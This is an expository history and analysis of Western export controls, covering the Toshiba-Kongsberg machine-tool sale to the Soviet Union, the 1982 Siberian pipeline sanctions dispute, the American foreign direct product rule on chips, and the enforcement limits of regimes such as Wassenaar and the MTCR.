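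Kongsberg's computer division had hardly ever made a profit and was threatened with closure. Norway's security police had warned that Soviet buyers looked for firms in financial trouble. Many Norwegian engineers also thought the embargo mainly protected American computer makers. Bernard Green, the British sales manager who negotiated for Kongsberg, later said the controllers were practically obsolete and had minimal military value. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Wicken found similar contempt for the rules in the Norwegian trade press.

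### Which checks failed

| Step | What the firms did | Why nobody stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese licence, 1981 | Toshiba Machine declared a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. | Officials did not notice that the model was missing from the company's sales brochures. |
| Norwegian licence, 1982 | Kongsberg declared a two-axis controller. | The Trade Ministry relied on the company's description. |
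| CoCom review | The firms described goods that needed no exception. | Delegates had no case to examine. |
| Shipment, 1983–84 | The machines left Japan under a false description. | Customs officers checked papers and could not judge the machines. |
| Installation | Technicians set up nine-axis control at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. | No Western official inspected the site. |
| Second sale, 1984 | Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million as "drilling machines". | The Japanese ministry approved the export without question. |

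CoCom's certificates against diversion did not stop these sales because the exporters openly named Leningrad as the destination and lied about the product. Technical checks on cargo, like those France made in the 1950s, might have exposed the fraud in a Japanese port in 1983, although the firms had altered the machines to look less capable. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, Kongsberg employees converted the machines back in Leningrad.

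The Japanese licensing office, part of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), may have gone beyond overlooking the fraud and helped Toshiba Machine get around CoCom's rules. Wrubel cites a Japanese newspaper report that a MITI official had written the company a memo on how to do so.

Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to Leningrad six times to install the first four machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed none of this until 1985.

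### How the sale came to light

In the most common account, Kumagai lost his job at Wako Koeki and threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. When nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. But Pentagon officials said they had pieced the sale together from a series of clues. In one version, reported by King's College London, they first noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Others credited the exposure of John Walker, an American naval officer who had sold submarine secrets to Moscow.

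Several of these accounts could be partly true, but the letter has the best support. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, later reminded Japan's prime minister that Japanese officials had known of the matter since 1985, which fits the date of the letter. None of the accounts credits a licensing or customs officer.

The disclosure did not lead to quick action. MITI opened an inquiry in early 1986, but Toshiba Machine's employees lied and destroyed documents, apparently with their president's approval, and MITI closed the case. In December 1986 two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo to describe the sale in detail. Norway heard about the sale at a CoCom meeting in late January 1987. Its Trade Ministry then reread Kongsberg's licence applications and found no sign of a violation, because Kongsberg had written them to hide it. The Norwegian defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst,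 explained that earlier American accusations had turned out to be false alarms.

On 12 March 1987 Richard Perle, the Pentagon official responsible for export controls, hinted at the case in Congress, and the *Washington Times* soon published it. Wicken thinks Perle's office probably leaked the story. Congress was considering looser controls on American exports to other CoCom countries, and the case was strong evidence that those countries could not be trusted to prevent re-exports. Violations were common. After tightening enforcement in 1982, American officials uncovered 2,851 attempts at illegal high-technology exports from the United States in little more than two years.

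### How Japan and Norway responded

Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine's offices and employees' homes on 30 April and arrested two senior managers on 26 May. The government banned the company from trading with 14 communist countries for a year. It also stopped C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to communist countries for three months and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. King's College London cites an estimate that the one-year ban cost Toshiba Machine over $100 million, or 12 percent of its exports.

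Toshiba Machine's president resigned in May. The chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba Corporation, resigned on 1 July as an apology, though lawyers hired by Toshiba concluded that the parent had known nothing.

According to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), a Japanese law of September 1987 raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and gave prosecutors five years to bring charges. It also let the government ban a firm's exports for up to three years instead of one. Japan promised to double its export inspectors to 80, while the US Commerce Department had more than 500.

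Norway charged Green on 28 April and announced the next day that it was closing Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, including its Moscow office. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk got a new chief executive, and employees who had worked on sales to the Soviet bloc could not work for the company again.

Prosecution was harder because breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime under Norwegian law. The police had to charge Green with giving the Trade Ministry false information instead. A two-year time limit on charges for export violations also ran out on 4 June, before the police had charged anyone else, which enraged members of Congress. By October the police had charged three Kongsberg officials.

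The Norwegian government proposed a law with a ten-year time limit and prison terms of up to five years. The law would also cover services, know-how, goods in transit and negligence. Norway planned to add four licensing officers and five to ten customs specialists, a large increase given that, by Perle's count, only six officials had overseen its export licensing.

These reforms support the view of Chayes and Chayes that governments often break agreements because they lack capacity. Neither government appears to have wanted the sale, and both had too few staff and laws too weak to prevent it. But Japan and Norway adopted the reforms only after heavy American pressure. Japan had known of the allegation for more than a year and had done little beyond asking the suspect about it.

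### What the Norwegian police found

The Norwegian government wanted to show that it could handle the Kongsberg case on its own, so the police reviewed the company's exports back to 1974. In October 1987 they reported on 141 controllers sold to the Soviet Union and judged that 112 of them had been sold in breach of CoCom's rules. Wicken gives a breakdown of all but one of these.

| Controllers | Number | Position under CoCom's rules |
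|---|---|---|
| Programmable models, 1974–76 | 32 | Members disagreed about whether the rules covered them. |
| Two axes | 29 | Allowed |
| Three axes | 55 | Allowed with a special licence, which Kongsberg had not requested |
| Four axes | 7 | Banned, but reportedly used on three-axis machines |
| Five or nine axes, or programmable models after 1976 | 17 | Banned |

The total of 112 excludes only the two-axis controllers, so it includes the 32 early models, for which the police did not blame Kongsberg, and many three-axis ones that Norway would probably have licensed. The 17 controllers in the last row were more serious. Three went to a factory in Volgodonsk, four went to Leningrad on Toshiba's machines, and ten were for five-axis machines from the French company Forrest Line.

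Kongsberg sold many of its controllers through machine builders in other countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police named these companies as suspected violators: Ratier Forrest in France; Schiess, Dörries and Donauwerke in West Germany; Innocenti in Italy; and KTM in Britain. Only West Germany answered Norway's requests for help. Japan had not let Norwegian police interview several Japanese suspects. In Norway itself, Trade Ministry officials had destroyed important documents about the sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported that the police also passed on information suggesting that American companies had broken the rules.

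Some governments that ignored Norway still looked into the problem. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, writes that the affair forced France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to run their own investigations, which found more offences. They may have preferred to examine their own companies in private. But the evidence about a controller made in Norway, fitted in France and delivered to Leningrad was spread across three countries, so police in any one of them could see only part of the sale.

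### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quiet?

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Pentagon said undoing the harm would cost at least $1 billion. Wrubel cites estimates of more than $10 billion for modifying detection equipment and, from a Pentagon official, $25 billion to $30 billion for antisubmarine work over 15 to 20 years.

The larger figures seem to include the whole cost of keeping up with quieter submarines, much of which the navy would have had to pay even without the sale. It spent or budgeted $15 billion on new detection systems from 1983 to 1987, starting before Washington knew about the sale.

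In May 1987 a senior American official said the sale had made Soviet submarines at least ten times quieter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Norwegian Calls Soviet Arms Bid 'a Good Deal'*. Others in Washington said the submarines' noise had fallen to a twentieth of its earlier level.

Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements halved their noise about every three years. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes ten years and a twentyfold one about thirteen. Toshiba's first machines had been in place for only about three and a half years when the official spoke. The existing trend would have cut noise by a factor of about 2.2 in that time, so to explain a tenfold drop, the machines would have had to cut it by a further factor of 4.5.

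The dates of the new submarines also fit poorly with the claim that the machines made them quieter. Two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis machines were working by late 1984. Norway's chief of defence listed four new classes as quieter than older submarines, and Wicken gives their dates as 1981 for Oscar, 1983 for Typhoon, 1984 for Sierra and 1985 for Akula. Oscar came before the machines, and Typhoon appeared at the same time at best. American officials also came to believe that the shipyard used the five-axis machines for submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If so, the propeller machines started work too late for every class except perhaps Akula.

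However, a shipyard can put a new propeller on an old submarine. American officials described a noisy Soviet submarine that an American submarine had followed to port. It was much quieter when it next went to sea. This supports their claim better than the new classes do, since the hull and engine were presumably the same. But the yard could have insulated the machinery during the same visit, and machinery was probably the main source of noise in nuclear submarines.

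The propeller might also have come from a French machine. In the mid-1970s, Kongsberg supplied controllers for Ratier Forrest's five-axis machines, including some for the Baltic shipyard. Toshiba employees who visited the yard said they saw a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" of the kind suited to quiet submarines.

Soviet scientists had published important research on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974, and American yards still finished much of their propeller work by hand. Norwegian experts therefore thought that the Soviet Union could already make quiet propellers, but only slowly. The new machines would have let it make many more for its fleet of about 300 submarines. This seems the most plausible account of the harm, which was serious but does not justify seeking compensation for the whole Soviet advance in quiet submarines.

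### How the American penalty shrank

Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol in July 1987. The Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment by Jake Garn of Utah to ban most Toshiba imports. The ban would have cost Toshiba about $2.5 billion a year in sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*. Other proposals would have made Japan and Norway pay for better submarine detection.

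The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), the White House argued that the real problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments had to fix. The State Department warned that punishing allied companies would discourage cooperation and invite retaliation. It preferred discretionary penalties with vague standards, because precise standards could show exporters how to break the rules without being punished. Japan and Norway agreed to work with the United States on detecting submarines as an alternative to compensation.

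Toshiba spent $3 million on lobbying, but its American customers may have mattered more because they were employers in congressmen's own districts. Tektronix, an electronics company in Oregon, used Toshiba's memory chips in many products and could not get enough from other suppliers. It lobbied alongside Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Compaq. Other firms sold Toshiba's telephones and copiers under their own names, and Toshiba employed 6,000 people in the United States.

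House and Senate negotiators agreed on a much narrower penalty in March 1988. The trade act became law that August, and President Reagan's executive order of 27 December, reproduced in the U.S. Code, put the sanctions into effect for three years. Federal agencies could not buy from Toshiba Corporation, Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk or Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. The import ban covered only Toshiba Machine and the trading subsidiary, which Norway had already decided to close. Toshiba Corporation could still sell televisions and chips to American companies and consumers.

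The expected cost to Toshiba was about $200 million a year, or 8 percent of what the Senate's version would have cost it. Lobbying was one reason for the reduction, but there were others. The House had passed its version of the bill, without sanctions, before the scandal, so some compromise was likely, and Japan had meanwhile strengthened its law. Still, American buyers' dependence on Toshiba made the full ban hard to carry out, just as NATO's need for Danish forces had made it hard to end aid to Denmark.

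Even the reduced penalty was large compared with the sales. The two Toshiba contracts brought in about $28 million. If a firm thought it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, a Japanese ban costing $100 million in exports would mean an expected loss of $25 million, slightly less than the sale was worth. Adding $600 million in lost American sales would raise the expected loss to $175 million. Nobody had threatened such sanctions in 1981, so they could not have deterred Toshiba Machine, and they would deter other firms only if those firms believed Washington would impose them again.

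### A standing law for later violations

Congress therefore wrote a permanent rule into the same act. The U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* requires the President to punish a foreign firm that breaks its own country's CoCom-based rules if the breach substantially improves Soviet-bloc capabilities in submarines, missiles or other critical technologies. The firm loses federal contracts and the right to sell to the United States for two to five years. The rule applies to violations after 23 August 1988.

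The customers who had defended Toshiba would have welcomed the exceptions, which cover existing contracts, spare parts, and components that American products need. The Pentagon can also keep buying essential defence goods from a firm if there is no other supplier.

A parent company is exempt from the sanctions only if it did not knowingly break the rules and its government had an effective export control system at the time. The criteria for an effective system are much the same as those the 1988 act set for licence-free exports. An innocent parent in a country with weak controls could therefore lose its American sales because of a subsidiary's crime. This gave large exporters a reason to want stricter enforcement at home, which American diplomats had sought for decades with limited success.

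The law also requires the President to discuss compensation with the offending firm and its government, and allows the Attorney General to sue the firm for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. After the Toshiba case, a court would have had reason to doubt the Pentagon's figures.

This law applied only to firms that had broken their own country's rules. In the 1982 dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline, by contrast, the United States had tried to control European companies whose own governments ordered them to deliver.

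## What happened when the United States applied its law to firms in allied countries?

The United States has at times tried to stop allied firms from making sales that their own governments allowed. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, it gave way within five months. Since 2020 it has claimed similar authority over sales of computer chips, with much more success.

Allies were already disputing such claims in 1955. The CFEP Drafting Group recorded that some considered American materials "nationalized" once a local firm had processed them or built them into something else. On this view, American copper became an allied product when an allied factory made it into cable, and Washington had no right to object if the cable went to the Soviet bloc. Some governments also called American inquiries into their traders an invasion of sovereignty, or even commercial espionage. They objected to penalties on banks,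 carriers and forwarding agents that had played only a small part in a deal. But the group knew of only one penalty on a foreign trader that had caused a major public quarrel, so it doubted that the policy had lost the United States much goodwill.

### Four claims over one machine

Suppose a German company builds a machine for coating silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips, and wants to sell it to a Chinese factory for $1 million. German law allows the sale, but the United States could claim authority over it in four ways.

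The oldest American claim to jurisdiction covers American goods even after they leave the United States. If an American vacuum pump would need a licence to go from the United States to China, the German company that bought it also needs American permission to re-export it there. But the company's machine is German, so someone has to decide whether the machine also needs American permission once the pump is built into it.

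Under the de minimis rule, the company's machine needs an American licence to go to China if more than 25 percent of its value comes from American parts that would need a licence to go there on their own. For a few heavily embargoed countries, such as Cuba and Iran, the limit is 10 percent. If the machine is worth $1 million and contains $300,000 of such parts, their share is 30 percent and the rule covers the machine. If the company replaces one of them, a $100,000 pump, with a Japanese pump, the share falls to 20 percent and the rule no longer covers the machine. The United States thereby accepts part of the argument its allies made in 1955, but the rule also rewards the company for buying less from America.

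A claim based on ownership covers the seller. If a Texas company owns a German one, the United States can claim authority over the German company's exports, whatever they contain. It has made such claims mostly through economic sanctions, such as those on Cuba, and seldom through ordinary export controls.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how the company made the machine, which need not contain any American parts. The rule can apply if the machine is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. Each version of the rule also specifies which products and which buyers or destinations it covers. If the German engineers relied on listed American software and the rule covers sales of such machines to China, the company needs an American licence even if it changes the pump. All four claims depend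 on somebody transferring a product or know-how, so remote access to computing power needs separate rules.

### The pipeline from Siberia

*Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) describes a plan to carry 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year from the Urengoy field in Siberia to Western Europe. European firms would supply most of the compressors, which push gas along the line, and European banks would lend the money. The Reagan administration feared that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis. It also expected gas sales to earn the Soviet Union hard currency for buying Western technology. European governments wanted to depend less on oil from the Middle East, and their engineering firms needed orders during a recession.

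A similar quarrel arose in 1962, when Washington tried to block the supply of large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. According to a newspaper article in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982), only West Germany made its companies break their contracts, while Britain, Italy, Japan and Sweden kept supplying pipe. The Soviet Union made no pipe of that size in 1961 but was making 600,000 tons a year by 1965, and it finished the pipeline only slightly late. Angela Stent, a scholar of German-Soviet relations, told the newspaper that the Germans would not give up business to their competitors again.

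On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December he stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The allies had about five hours' warning, according to Nephew's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019). General Electric could no longer ship $175 million of rotors and other compressor parts to AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, which were building turbines to its designs. But the French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make the rotors under a General Electric licence, so unless Washington could stop it, the ban might do little more than move the order from America to France.

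The State Department wanted to leave existing contracts alone if the allies made credit more expensive for the Soviet Union. Nephew describes an understanding that France would push for credit limits and the United States would support the franc. Officials in the Pentagon and the National Security Council opposed any such deal, and Reagan did not honour the understanding. After President Mitterrand announced that France would do no more, Reagan extended the ban to foreign firms on 18 June 1982.

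The allies thought the sacrifices were unequal. Reagan had campaigned against the embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union and refused to restore it. His administration had just announced heavy duties on European steel. In 1981 Japan had agreed to Reagan's request that its firm Komatsu give up a sale of pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days later, by Nephew's account, the Commerce Department let Komatsu's American rival Caterpillar sell such machines instead. Hardt and Gold add that Caterpillar's licence barred the use of its machines on the export pipeline. The December sanctions then blocked Caterpillar's sale, and in February 1982 Japan's Export-Import Bank announced that Komatsu could complete its sale.

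### What the June rules claimed

The new rules combined three of the claims in the German example. They required American permission to re-export American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. They covered any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was. They also covered foreign products made with American technical data if one of three conditions held:

- the United States had required a written assurance when the data left the country;
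- an American company received royalties or other payment for the data;
- the foreign company had agreed to follow American export rules.

The last condition was probably Washington's best argument, because General Electric's licensees had promised to obey American re-export rules. The Congressional Research Service noted that since the early 1950s the United States had required American firms selling or licensing technology abroad to obtain this promise from the buyer.

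In legal comments delivered on 12 August, the European Community (1982) answered that a private contract could not give the United States authority that international law denied it. A state may generally regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals. The International Court of Justice had determined a company's nationality mainly by where it was incorporated and had its registered office, so a French subsidiary of a Texas firm was French. The Community also restated the objection of 1955 in more general terms, rejecting the idea that technology stays American wherever it goes: "Goods and technology do not have any nationality."

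The United States had based the rules on the foreign policy section of its export law rather than the national security section, which made it harder to argue that it was protecting its own security. The Community also pointed out that the United States forbade its own companies to join boycotts organised by foreign governments.

The other main complaint was that the companies had signed their contracts when no American rule blocked them. Earlier American embargoes on Iran and on grain had spared existing contracts. General Electric's licensees could at least have known that American rules might change, but many subcontractors used no American technology and had promised nothing. They would still lose their work if the main suppliers stopped.

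### Orders to deliver and penalties for delivering

On 22 July the French government ordered its companies to honour their contracts. In early August Britain gave the same order to John Brown and three other companies, under the Protection of Trading Interests Act. Parliament had passed this blocking law in 1980, after American courts pursued British firms over an alleged uranium cartel. A blocking law forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws or protects them from the consequences of disobeying. In September Britain gave the same order to two British subsidiaries of American corporations. West Germany and Italy said publicly that their firms would honour their agreements.

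Dresser France was in the hardest position. Its parent company in Dallas told it to stop work on 21 compressors for the pipeline. The French government then requisitioned its services under a 1959 law on national needs, so it would have broken French law by obeying its parent company. Dresser asked an American court to block the expected penalties, but the judge refused. The firm shipped three finished compressors from Le Havre in late August, and the US government penalised it at once.

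| Date (1982) | Firms | Shipment | American penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, France | Three compressors | Ban on all American goods, services and technology |
| 6 September | Nuovo Pignone, Italy | Two compressors | Ban on American oil and gas equipment and technology |
| 9 September | John Brown and three subsidiaries, Britain | Six turbines | Same as for Nuovo Pignone |
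| 5 October | AEG-Kanis, Mannesmann Anlagenbau and two Mannesmann subsidiaries, West Germany | Two turbines | Limited ban |

The American commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, hoped that the action against the French firms would deter others. Within about six weeks, companies in three more countries had shipped. By then Baldrige and three colleagues had advised Reagan to soften the penalties, and Dresser's penalty was apparently reduced to match the later ones. A ban limited to American oil and gas technology was unlikely to work. AEG-Kanis, for example, had a contract worth $265 million, and its parent had filed for receivership in August, so refusing to deliver might have done it more harm than losing the technology.

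A Dutch court reached the same result without a blocking law. Sensor Nederland, an American-owned Dutch company, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. Geophones help prospectors find oil. The goods were for the Soviet Union, and Sensor said the American embargo prevented delivery. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (2021), a judgment of September 1982 republished by Cambridge University Press, the court in The Hague decided that nationality, national security and effects inside the United States could not justify the American claim to jurisdiction, and ordered Sensor to deliver. An American-owned firm in Europe could therefore face a lawsuit from its customer for obeying the American embargo, even if its host government had issued no order.

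### The settlement of November 1982

Reagan lifted both the December and the June controls on 13 November. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said an agreement with the allies had made the sanctions unnecessary. The allies had agreed to study alternatives to buying more Soviet gas, strengthen controls on strategic technology and coordinate their lending to the East. They kept all the contracts that had caused the dispute, though Reagan said they would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas during the study.

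The British and French foreign ministers said the United States had lifted the sanctions independently, not as part of a bargain. Reagan's and Thatcher's wording is consistent with either an independent decision or a bargain. In *Reagan letter to Thatcher*, Reagan (1982) calls the lifting a "separate decision" but also says he made it with the "clear expectation" that the joint work would go ahead quickly. Prime Minister Thatcher, replying to a parliamentary question in the UK Parliament's *Soviet pipeline sanctions*, welcomes the lifting of the controls and the success of the talks in separate sentences.

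An internal American document in the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* proposed dropping only the retroactive parts of the controls, in return for "equivalent" allied measures. It also repeated three conditions for lifting the controls entirely: an end to martial law in Poland, freedom for political detainees, and talks between the government, Solidarity and the church. Martial law was still in force in November, when Washington gave up more than it had planned in return for studies and a pause in new gas contracts. It kept its legal claim, but in 1985 Congress restricted the President's power to use foreign policy controls to break existing contracts.

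A later CIA paper, *SIG-IEP Review of Public Information Strategy for East-West Economic Work Program*, credited the joint studies with tangible results, but it is weak evidence of success because it was written to plan how to present the programme to the public. In the six months after the dispute, European firms signed Soviet contracts worth $1.5 billion. American exporters found it harder to win European customers, who feared another embargo.

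### From Huawei to chipmaking equipment

*Hard Then, Harder Now* dates the foreign direct product rule to 1959. The June 1982 controls used the same idea to cover products that foreign firms had made with American data. The rule became far more powerful in 2020, when Washington used it against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

In 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of buyers for whom exporters need a licence. Huawei could still design its own chips and have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them. These chips contained too little American content to be controlled under the de minimis rule, but TSMC made them with American equipment. In May 2020 BIS claimed control over chips that foreign factories made from Huawei's designs using American equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to chips made with listed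 American technology whenever Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

The Huawei rule depended on who the buyer was. In October 2022 BIS added versions that covered certain advanced chips going to China and a wider range of items for Chinese supercomputers. A foreign chip sale could now need an American licence even if the Chinese buyer was not on a list. BIS also applied a version of the rule to 28 listed Chinese organisations. In October 2023 it cut the de minimis limit to zero for some advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on wafers.

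In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many kinds of chipmaking equipment. The research firm Rhodium Group called one provision a "single chip de minimis", because one American chip could be enough to bring a foreign-made machine under American control. If the $1 million coating machine were of a listed type and contained a $20 American chip, worth 0.002 percent of the machine's value, a maker in Singapore could need an American licence, though a maker in Germany would be exempt.

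### Why some allies were exempt

The equipment rules of December 2024 exempted exports from 33 countries, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, but not from Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption was for countries that had adopted equivalent controls, or that Washington expected to adopt them. This meant licensing the equipment under their own law and being willing to refuse the sales that worried Washington. The exemption mattered most for Japan and the Netherlands, which make a great deal of this equipment, while many of the other exempt countries make little.

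The exemption reduced the risk of another dispute like the one in 1982, because Dutch officials would decide whether a Dutch company could export, and the Dutch government would have no American order to block. It resembled Washington's offer in the 1980s of easier licences for countries whose controls were "comparable in practice" to CoCom's. However, the earlier offer eased existing controls, while the 2024 exemption was introduced along with the rule it applied to.

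The threat could also be useful before any rule took effect. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that Washington had "hammers in the background" in talks with allies but preferred not to use them because of the diplomatic damage. The proposed MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment would apply similar pressure.

### What the wider reach costs

The foreign direct product rule stopped TSMC's sales to Huawei, but the June 1982 controls failed to stop John Brown's sales to the Soviet Union. The difference is partly due to substitutes. The Soviet Union could build smaller turbines itself or use other European ones, but virtually every chip in the world depends on some American equipment or design software, according to Emily Kilcrease, an American specialist in economic security. A chipmaker that defied Washington could lose tools it needs every day.

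Britain and France ordered their firms to deliver, but Taiwan did not order TSMC to supply Huawei. If it had, TSMC would have faced the same choice as Dresser France and would have had much more to lose.

The pipeline dispute led many Europeans to favour stronger blocking laws. In February 1986 the European Parliament urged member states to copy the British act. Businesses and officials in every country that the National Academies panel visited in Europe and Asia opposed American re-export controls. The panel thought their anger was out of proportion to the burden, partly because foreign firms often ignored the rules, especially if a product had little American content. It also doubted that Washington could stop a sale from a distance if the seller's own government could not. As a less intrusive penalty, the United States could refuse further exports to a foreign firm that had re-exported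 American goods to a forbidden destination.

The European Union adopted its own blocking law in 1996. Global Sanctions' *United States* describes European and British measures that protect trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya from American law. These measures do not cover the American chip rules. A blocking law also cannot make a company value a sale to Iran more than access to the American market. Nephew found in 2019 that European firms generally continued to defer to American sanctions. The allied governments had more influence in 1982 because they were ordering firms to make sales the firms already wanted to make.

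China has more ways to retaliate than the Soviet Union had. It issued blocking rules in 2021 and has repeatedly restricted exports of minerals that manufacturers need. Lind and Mastanduno report that China threatened to cut off South Korea's supply of rare earths if it sent equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. Washington has long claimed the same kind of control over re-exports. In October 2025 China went further and announced a rule covering foreign-made products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. It suspended the rule the following month, but an allied manufacturer could one day need permission from both Washington and Beijing for the same sale.

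Over time, such controls also hurt American suppliers, because foreign firms remove American parts from their products. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, which had no de minimis limit, so a single American part could put a European satellite under American control. A French manufacturer responded by building satellites without American parts, which it could launch on Chinese rockets. Lind and Mastanduno blame restrictions of this kind for the decline of American satellite makers, whose share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

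The controls probably explain only part of the fall. In 1998 Iridium and Globalstar were launching dozens of American-built satellites for their telephone networks, so the American share was unusually high. Both companies soon went bankrupt, and the collapse of the telecommunications boom cut new orders. Satellite orders were few and large, so a handful of contracts could change market shares considerably. European manufacturers were also becoming stronger competitors anyway.

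A satellite builder could replace American parts one at a time. Chipmakers would find it much harder to replace American production equipment and design software, so the foreign direct product rule may stay effective for longer than the satellite controls did. But the rule also gives chipmakers a reason to support new suppliers of that equipment and software. If those suppliers succeed, the United States will lose both the sales and its legal control over the chips.

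## How do the regimes formed since the 1970s hold their members to the rules?

Since the 1970s, supplier states have formed four lasting export control regimes, and none of them can punish a member that breaks its rules. Each regime has a control list and licensing guidelines, which members apply through their own laws. Governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. They founded the Australia Group after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed.

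| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | 1996 |
| Target | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Missiles and drones that could carry such weapons | Dangerous build-ups of conventional arms and related dual-use items |
| Members | 48 | 42 states and the EU | 35 | 42 |
| Is Russia a member? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
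| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Notice of refused licences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for sales to non-members |
| Selling what another member refused | Consult first | Consult first | Consult first | Allowed, with notice afterwards for sensitive items |
| Penalty from the regime | None | None | None | None |

### The rule against undercutting

Suppose Germany refuses to let a firm sell a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, to a trading company it suspects of buying for a weapons programme. The trader then approaches an Italian manufacturer. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), Italy must consult Germany before licensing an "essentially identical" sale. Germany can explain its suspicions, but Italy makes the decision.

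For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee, the party receiving the goods. If the trader orders through a new company, Italy may no longer have a duty to consult. The duty also ends if Germany's refusal expires or Germany withdraws it. The duty does not cover refusals under catch-all controls, which let a government stop an unlisted item because of its suspected use. So if a buyer chooses a fermenter slightly too small for the list, Germany could refuse the export and Italy could allow it without breaking the rule.

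MTCR partners have a similar duty. According to India Strategic's *What is MTCR?*, they must consult each other before considering the export of a listed item that another partner has refused. The only exports the MTCR absolutely prohibits are production facilities for its most sensitive items, such as large rockets. Partners are expected to follow all consensus decisions, but the MTCR places no legal obligation on them.

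The regimes have more influence over governments that want to join than over members. The Australia Group expects an applicant to have adequate licensing and enforcement and to be willing to impose legal penalties on exporters who break the rules. A government may pass a better law to win admission, but once it is a member, it can block any collective decision against it.

The other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could do little when Russia agreed in 2000 to supply uranium fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. India did not accept the international inspections that the group required, but Russia argued that the fuel was needed for safety, which the guidelines allowed as an exception. Most other members rejected this argument. Russia delivered the fuel in 2001 anyway, and the group imposed no penalty.

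### What ended with CoCom's prior review

When CoCom ended in 1994, its members lost the right to examine and block one another's most sensitive sales in advance. The United States wanted CoCom's successor to include Russia and other former targets. Members no longer agreed on which countries to embargo, and few wanted to let other members veto their sales.

Under Wassenaar's rules, one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If Germany refuses to license a sensitive machine tool for a buyer outside the arrangement, Italy can approve the same sale without consulting the other members. It should notify them afterward, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. By then the machine may already be running in the buyer's factory, leaving the other members able to object only after delivery.

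Members also no longer see sales that none of them has refused. If a buyer goes to Italy first, Germany has issued no refusal, so Italy has no undercutting to report. Under CoCom, every member would have reviewed the sale, whichever country the buyer approached first.

In exchange, members of the newer regimes routinely get warnings from one another, because a notice of refusal names the buyer. CoCom, which had no common watch list, did not routinely pass on such warnings. Exporters also avoid the long waits for approval they faced under CoCom.

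### Russia's vote on the control list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's common list changes only by consensus, so a single member can still keep an item off it. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2015) lists both Russia and Ukraine as members. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an overview by an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, says that members lost CoCom's veto over changes to the list. This is true in the sense that each government can adopt whatever national controls it likes.

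Russia therefore still had a vote on what Wassenaar controls after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, even though it was the main target of Western export controls. Western governments have since blamed Russia for blocking most of the additions they wanted, including quantum computers and newer chipmaking technology. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many proposals Russia blocked. The Swedish arms control research institute SIPRI (2022) found that the invasion had also made consensus in the MTCR even harder to reach.

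The Wassenaar Arrangement's notices of refused sales are of little help against Russia. They cover only sales to non-members, and Russia is a member, so a government that refuses to sell it a machine has no duty under the arrangement to tell the others.

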